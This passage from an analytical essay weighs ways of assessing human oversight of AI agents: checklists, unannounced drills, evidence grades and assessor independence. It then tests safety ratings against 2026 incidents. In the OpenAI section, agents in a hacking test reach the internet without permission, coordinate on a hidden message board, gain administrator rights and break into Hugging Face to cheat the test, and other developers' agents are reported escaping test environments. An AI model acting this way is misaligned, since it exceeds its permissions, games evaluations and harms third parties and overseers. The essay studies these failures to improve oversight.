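Several things may explain the difference. Ontario's patients already had fewer recorded complications and deaths, which left less room for improvement. The hospitals in the first study also received far more help. Each had a local leader and its management's support, and the researchers told each leader where the hospital's existing practice fell short. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. In Ontario, some hospitals may have adopted the form without the intended change in teamwork. The 2009 study may also have overestimated the effect, as before-and-after studies can.

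The Ontario teams also probably used the checklist less often than their hospitals reported. The Hospitalist published remarks by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In the earlier study, Haynes and colleagues recorded whether each patient received all six basic safety steps, and the share rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. More than two in five patients still missed at least one step, even though the hospitals had a great deal of support and knew that researchers were recording the results. Completing six steps is not the same as completing the checklist, but a report of over 90% looks optimistic by comparison.

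Later research is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies and reaches the conclusion in its title. However, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a study of every acute hospital in Scotland, where the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Other patients showed no comparable improvement over the same period. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the checklist may not account for the whole fall.

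The surgical checklist also works differently from the retailer's questionnaire. Surgeons and nurses go through it together while they can still prevent a mistake, whereas someone at A answers 20 questions at a desk once a year. B could use a list like the surgical one. Before releasing each batch, its supervisor might check whether any payee is new, any bank account has changed and any two amounts are identical. The evidence from surgery gives some reason to think this could help, but it doesn't support treating the number of ticks as a measure of safety. Haynes and colleagues judged their checklist by counting deaths and complications, and Ontario's hospitals reported nearly full marks without a measurable benefit.

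### Testing oversight instead of scoring it

Sceptics of scoring would test what happens when something goes wrong instead of asking organisations what safeguards they have. At B, a tester could set up a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to B, so that no money leaves the company. Over a month, the tester would send in 20 false invoices at times the supervisor doesn't know, and measure the share of bad payments the supervisor catches, how long she takes to press the freeze switch, and whether the agent then stops. The tester should report the slowest response as well as the average, because a single slow response is enough to let a fraud through.

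One such drill would have shown that A's 90% score was misleading, because the agent would have kept making payments after the clerk asked for a suspension. A small firm with few records could pass the same drill if its owner walked over and switched the agent off.

Supporters of design reviews reply that a test covers only the conditions on the day. If B's supervisor catches 17 of the 20 false invoices, or 85%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Even if she caught all 20, she might miss about one in seven over the long run. To be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 1%, the tester would need to see her catch about 300 in a row. That might be possible for invoices, but no company will stage 300 emergency shutdowns.

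The false invoices also resemble only the frauds the tester has thought of. If the invoices all come from the same dummy supplier, the supervisor may learn to recognise the name. A drill on a quiet Tuesday gives little idea of what would happen on Christmas Eve with half the staff away. A test result can also become a target, just as a checklist score can. If the supervisor's bonus depends on catching planted invoices, she may look for those and pay less attention to everything else.

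A test can also fail to reveal that a control is missing. B's supervisor could catch every false invoice sent to the supplier agent while nobody watches the refund agent. An assessor with B's list of agents and its staff rota would find that gap in minutes. At A, the assessor doesn't need a drill, because the IT contract already shows that nobody can stop an agent in time.

This suggests starting with a design review, which takes little effort and can rule out an arrangement that could never work, as at A. A drill is then worth running where the design looks sound, especially if failure would be serious. The sceptics are right that oversight should not be rated as working until somebody has tried it. But a drill alone could have given B a good result while leaving its customers' refunds unprotected.

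### Grading the evidence

The retailer can keep its 20 questions if it also records what each answer rests on. The evidence grade does this. For B's freeze switch, the four grades would look like this:

| Evidence grade | What the assessor has | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The supervisor says she can freeze the agent | B believes that it has a working switch |
| Document | A written procedure says who may use the switch | B intends her to have this power |
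| Inspection | The login settings allow her to suspend the agent | The design was adequate on the day of the visit |
| Test | In an unannounced drill, she freezes the agent before the next batch goes out | The switch and the supervisor worked under those conditions |

An assessor can then set a minimum grade of evidence for each rating. Authority could be rated "strong" in design only after an inspection, and "strong" in use only after a test. A's result would be reported as "18 of 20, all on statements", which should worry the retailer more than a plain 90%. The retailer probably can't afford to test 20 items at 500 suppliers. It could accept statements about training and signatures, inspect the stop at every supplier whose agents move large sums, and run drills at a few of those suppliers.

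An evidence grade still does not show how demanding a test was. If B warns its supervisor and runs the drill at noon, the grade is "test", the same as for an unannounced drill at three in the morning. The assessor also has to describe the conditions.

In the assurance framework that Kim and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, assessors from outside the development team interview people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects. They use the answers to rate the process of building and running the system, and they use data, code, models and documents to rate its outcomes. Each rating has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". An organisation that has a procedure for rolling back a harmful model, but may never have tested it, gets only the second level, "basic", for that outcome. The third level requires a tested procedure and defined roles.

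The weakest stage in the system's life sets the overall grade, so good work on data can't make up for poor monitoring. The lowest overall grade applies when the assessors did not get enough access to do the assessment, so Organisation A could not improve its result by hiding the IT contract.

Even so, A might score surprisingly well. The levels for correcting harm cover whether a rollback exists and whether somebody has tested it, but not how fast it works, so an assessor could reasonably rate A's slow procedure for suspending logins as "basic". If A rated at least "basic" on everything else, its overall grade would be the second highest of four, which means adequate compliance with baseline expectations. Adding a requirement that the stop take effect before the harm becomes permanent would prevent this.

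The framework has had only an early trial. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents that the company had already withdrawn, and seven about the housing tool. They did not collect the data, performance records or documents needed to rate outcomes, so the pilots mainly tested the part of the method that relies on what people say. The interviews did reveal problems, including a project that went ahead because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI.

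Six experts also judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, and most thought it sound. But one could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a proper test would follow organisations over several years. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

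### Who does the assessing

An evidence grade doesn't show who collected the evidence. Bogen describes assessors with varying degrees of independence, and the more independent ones tend to see less of the system they are assessing.

| Independence | Typical assessor | Advantage | What the assessor may miss or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation's own staff | Direct access to systems and frank colleagues | Unwelcome findings, and harms that insiders underestimate |
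| Moderate | An outside firm under contract | Some access to internal documents and staff | Criticism that could cost the firm future work |
| High | Journalists, academics and campaign groups | Freedom to choose the questions and publish the answers | Internal controls, unreleased systems and later changes |

Two audits of hiring software show how much audits in the middle group can vary. HireVue, which sold an assessment based on video interviews, hired the audit firm ORCAA to check its claims about bias. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not state how much influence the company had over the wording. Another hiring company, pymetrics, worked with university researchers, who published their contract, audit plan and budget. The company paid the university before seeing the results, and the contract barred it from editing the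 findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for an apparent conflict of interest.

An assessor's independence can't make up for poor evidence. The retailer was completely independent of A and still arrived at a score of 90%. It would have learned more from a drill run by A's own staff, provided that A reported the result honestly. Bogen's scale helps an assessor judge how far to trust a finding, but the assessor also needs the evidence grade to say what the finding was about.

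B could have its own staff open the login settings and set up the dummy supplier, while an outside assessor chose the invoices and the nights. B would pay in advance and have no right to change the report. The retailer might also want a say in who the assessor is. The US Justice Department's settlement with Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements let Meta propose the outside reviewer who would check its compliance, but the government could refuse and ask the court to choose somebody else. The retailer could write a similar right of refusal into its contract with B.

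## Whether scores gave warning of the oversight failures of 2026

An insurer buys oversight ratings in the hope that they predict which companies will have more failures, or worse ones. The events of 2026 allow a rough check, because AI developers disclosed that their own agents had escaped from test environments, and assessors had already published grades and warnings about those developers.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

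The fullest account concerns OpenAI. In July, agents taking an internal test of hacking ability got onto the internet, which the test environment should have prevented. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, OpenAI sets out what its staff knew at each point.

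| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no action |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
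| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

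OpenAI's staff therefore had a first warning more than six weeks before the break-in and a second two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Even the alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it came from activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

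Of the six dimensions used for A and B, coverage and escalation had the clearest problems. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused it on agents that write code for its staff rather than on research tests. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that agents were using a message board, although another team had seen this in May.

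Authority to intervene is harder to judge. Responders stopped the tests on 19 July, so they could probably have done so on 27 June, but they decided it wasn't necessary. An assessor might correctly have rated their authority as strong in June, and the test would still have continued. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such activity, so the design may have been weaker than this suggests.

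OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to have software check the reasoning of every model that can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes when the software finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

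OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had already studied the incident and improved its searches for this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitoring will handle something new. A page also stops nothing unless someone acts on it, and the people who read the alert of 27 June let the test continue.

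The published independent investigation does not settle these points. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. But the agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings. Even so, most public evidence about its oversight consists of company statements,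 which have the lowest evidence grade.

### Incidents at the other developers

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also reported agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more such cases across all the major AI companies. METR's cases appear in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

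This evidence indicates that all four companies had incidents of some kind, but it doesn't establish that Google's or Meta's agents broke into anyone else's systems. It also can't support a fair count of incidents for each company, because METR let the companies redact or anonymise information about themselves and tried not to invite comparisons between them.

### The ranking and the advice in the AI Safety Index

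The same four companies received the four highest overall grades in the July AI Safety Index, from Anthropic's C+ to Meta's D+. The higher grades therefore did not go to the developers that avoided incidents. A naive reading would even treat a good grade as a sign of danger. If grades were unrelated to incidents, the chance that the four companies with incidents would be exactly the top four of the nine graded would be only 1 in 126.

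A better explanation is that METR examined only these four of the nine companies, so any incidents at xAI or DeepSeek were less likely to become public.

The four companies may also differ from the rest in ways that make incidents more likely, however good their oversight is. A weak agent can't break out of a test environment even if nobody is watching it. The Future of Life Institute opens the July edition by describing how Anthropic's Mythos system can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the kind of ability an escape requires.

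The testing that helped OpenAI's grade also created opportunities for its agents to escape. OpenAI leads the index on risk assessment, partly because it runs a broad set of evaluations, and its agents escaped during an evaluation. To measure how dangerous a model can be, OpenAI switches off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have.

Disclosure adds to the distortion, because a developer can report only the incidents it notices. Even if OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would probably have announced the break-in, but outsiders might never have learned about the events of May. A developer that kept poor records and was unwilling to publish them could look safer than OpenAI.

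The grade also did not quite match what failed, because the index's risk assessment domain covers companies' current flagship models, while most of the July activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

One piece of advice in the index came closer to a warning than any of the grades did. The institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before the break-in. By then OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, but the company had not made this public.

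The advice was about models that a company runs internally, and such a model caused most of the damage. But the agents were taking a research test, which is different from broad internal use. OpenAI was already paying more attention to its internal coding agents than to its research tests, so it could have followed the institute's advice for the coding agents and still missed what happened in July.

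Hindsight also makes the match look better than it was. The institute gave OpenAI four recommendations, and the other three were to stop leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and enforceable, and to align its lobbying with its safety commitments. None of these has an obvious connection to the break-in, but if a leader had overruled the advisory group, readers would now credit that recommendation instead. The institute also told Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection, and a generous reader could match that to escaping agents too.

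The index also graded all nine companies D+ or lower for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the index's reviewers already had serious concerns about advanced AI. Their pessimism may be justified, and events in July gave some support to it. But low grades for all nine companies can't help a buyer choose between them.

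### A closer warning without a score

METR's assessment before the incident contained no grades, yet it came closer to predicting what happened. Its researchers examined the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. They had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the resulting publication among its work from March to June, so the publication preceded the break-in.

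METR defines a "rogue deployment" as agents operating on their own without anyone's knowledge or approval. It asked whether the companies' agents were able to start one, might try to, and could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that agents would be able to make one substantially harder to shut down in the coming months.

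The incident at OpenAI resembles that description. Hundreds of agents cooperated on something nobody had authorised, and more than a week passed before the company stopped them. The match isn't exact, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew the tests were running.

METR's access may explain why it gave a closer warning than the institute, which relied mainly on public documents. But METR gave no probability or date, and it reached the same verdict on all four companies, qualified by "plausibly", which makes it hard to prove wrong. The warning also did not prevent the incident. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, even though METR had prepared a private report for each company.

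### Sixty-two failures and the layers behind them

Telukunta and colleagues collected failures and worked out which parts of governance had contributed to them, rather than rating organisations first and waiting for failures. They screened 363 candidate cases from incident databases, company reports and researchers' disclosures, and kept 62 in which an AI agent had failed in practice. Of these, 37 were from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026.

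They sorted the cases into the four layers of the CASE framework. AI models extracted the relevant features from the source texts, and fixed rules converted these into layers. Each case has one primary layer, the earliest one that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked properly. Any other layer that contributed is secondary.

| Layer | Primary | Primary or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
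| Groups of agents | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Human supervision | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| Operation of the fleet | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

The two columns differ greatly on human supervision, and the rule about the earliest layer accounts for much of the difference. If A's agent pays an invoice twice, a check for duplicates inside the agent would have prevented it. The single agent is therefore the primary layer, even though the clerk also had no power to stop the payment. Telukunta and colleagues had expected many primary codes for groups of agents and human supervision, but those layers together received only 15%, and they acknowledge in the paper that their prediction failed.

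Telukunta and colleagues' main finding is that 51 of the 62 cases (82%) involved more than one layer. They take this as evidence that companies can't rely on controls over single agents alone. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how well the models identified the secondary layers.

Two checks of the coding produced quite different results. Claude Opus 4.8 coded all 363 candidates twice, using two wordings of the same instructions, and the two sets of codes agreed with a kappa of 0.83. The wording therefore made little difference, but the codes could still be wrong, because a model that misreads a case once may well misread it the same way again.

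GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another provider, then followed one of the two sets of instructions. Its agreement with Claude, measured by kappa, was 0.64. The models disagreed on 32 candidates, mostly about whether the system was acting as an autonomous agent. The paper's first author settled every disagreement, and this second check raised the number of cases from 50 to 62.

Both kappa values measure agreement on the primary layer, or on leaving a candidate out. The figures of 82% and 69% depend on the secondary layers, where the two providers' models had an average overlap of only 0.173. Overlap is the number of layers both models named, divided by the number either named. If one model named human supervision and fleet operation and the other named only human supervision, the overlap would be 0.5. With so little overlap, a different model could easily have produced a very different figure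 for human supervision.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 90% for the share of cases involving more than one layer. That range covers chance variation in a sample of 62, but not disagreement about how to code the cases.

Even with perfect coding, the study could not show that weak supervision predicts failure, because it has no comparison group. Weak supervision might be just as common at companies whose agents never failed. This is a real possibility because the 35 deployments that the paper scored separately averaged only 0.23 out of 1 for human supervision. Telukunta and colleagues did not test whether low scores preceded incidents, and they describe their studies as support for the framework's structure rather than precise measurements.

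### Designing a test of prediction

A proper test would need ratings that nobody can change later, so assessors would rate every organisation and deposit the full, dated dimension profiles with an independent body. Researchers would also have to choose their formulas in advance, and could then compare how well the average, the minimum, a floor rule and the separate ratings predicted failures over the next year or two. All three sides in the argument about aggregation currently lack this evidence.

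Every organisation would need to use the same definition of an incident. The events at OpenAI in May would count if the definition were that an agent used a system without authorisation, but probably not if it were that another organisation lost money or data.

The definition also must not make organisations look worse for noticing their own failures. One way to avoid this could be for outsiders to run the same search on every organisation's logs. Researchers could also measure how long each incident lasted before somebody stopped it, which is closer to what oversight is supposed to improve. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

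Incident counts mean little without data on how much the agents do. Suppose organisation A's agents make 10,000 payments in a year and have two incidents, while organisation B's make 100,000 and have five. B has more incidents, but its rate per payment is a quarter of A's. For an AI developer, a better measure of activity might be the hours that agents spend with access to tools, with separate figures for tests that switch off safeguards.

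The test would also need far more organisations than the index grades. Suppose 20% of organisations with weak authority to intervene have an incident in a year, compared with 10% of those with strong authority. Researchers would need about 200 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

With nine companies, the grades would have to predict incidents almost perfectly to look like more than coincidence. If four companies had incidents unrelated to their grades, the chance that they would be exactly the four with the lowest grades is 1 in 126. The chance that at least three would be among those four is 1 in 6, so one exception would make the result unconvincing.

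### What compulsory audits could add

Laws that require audits of AI developers, such as Illinois SB 315, could help provide some of this evidence. Their main advantage would be compulsory participation, whereas METR's pilot let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some decisions, such as which redactions it challenged.

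Audits are useful for prediction only if their results are comparable across developers. If auditors check whether each developer follows its own safety policy, two developers can both pass while following very different policies. Auditors would need to rate every developer on the same dimensions with the same anchors, and fix the ratings before the period under study. Developers would also need to report their exposure data and use one definition of an incident. An audit requirement alone would not guarantee any of this.

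The small number of companies would remain a problem. If a law covered a dozen large developers, ten years of annual audits would produce 120 results. Many would be repeat results from the same company under the same managers, so they would provide less evidence than results from 120 separate organisations.

The insurer with several hundred clients like A and B is in a better position. Its policies already define a claim, and it can ask how many payments each client's agents make. It would miss losses too small to claim for, and the results would be less clear if clients improved their oversight during the year. But if it rated every client before the cover began and kept those ratings unchanged, it could find out within a few years whether companies like A lose more money than companies like B.
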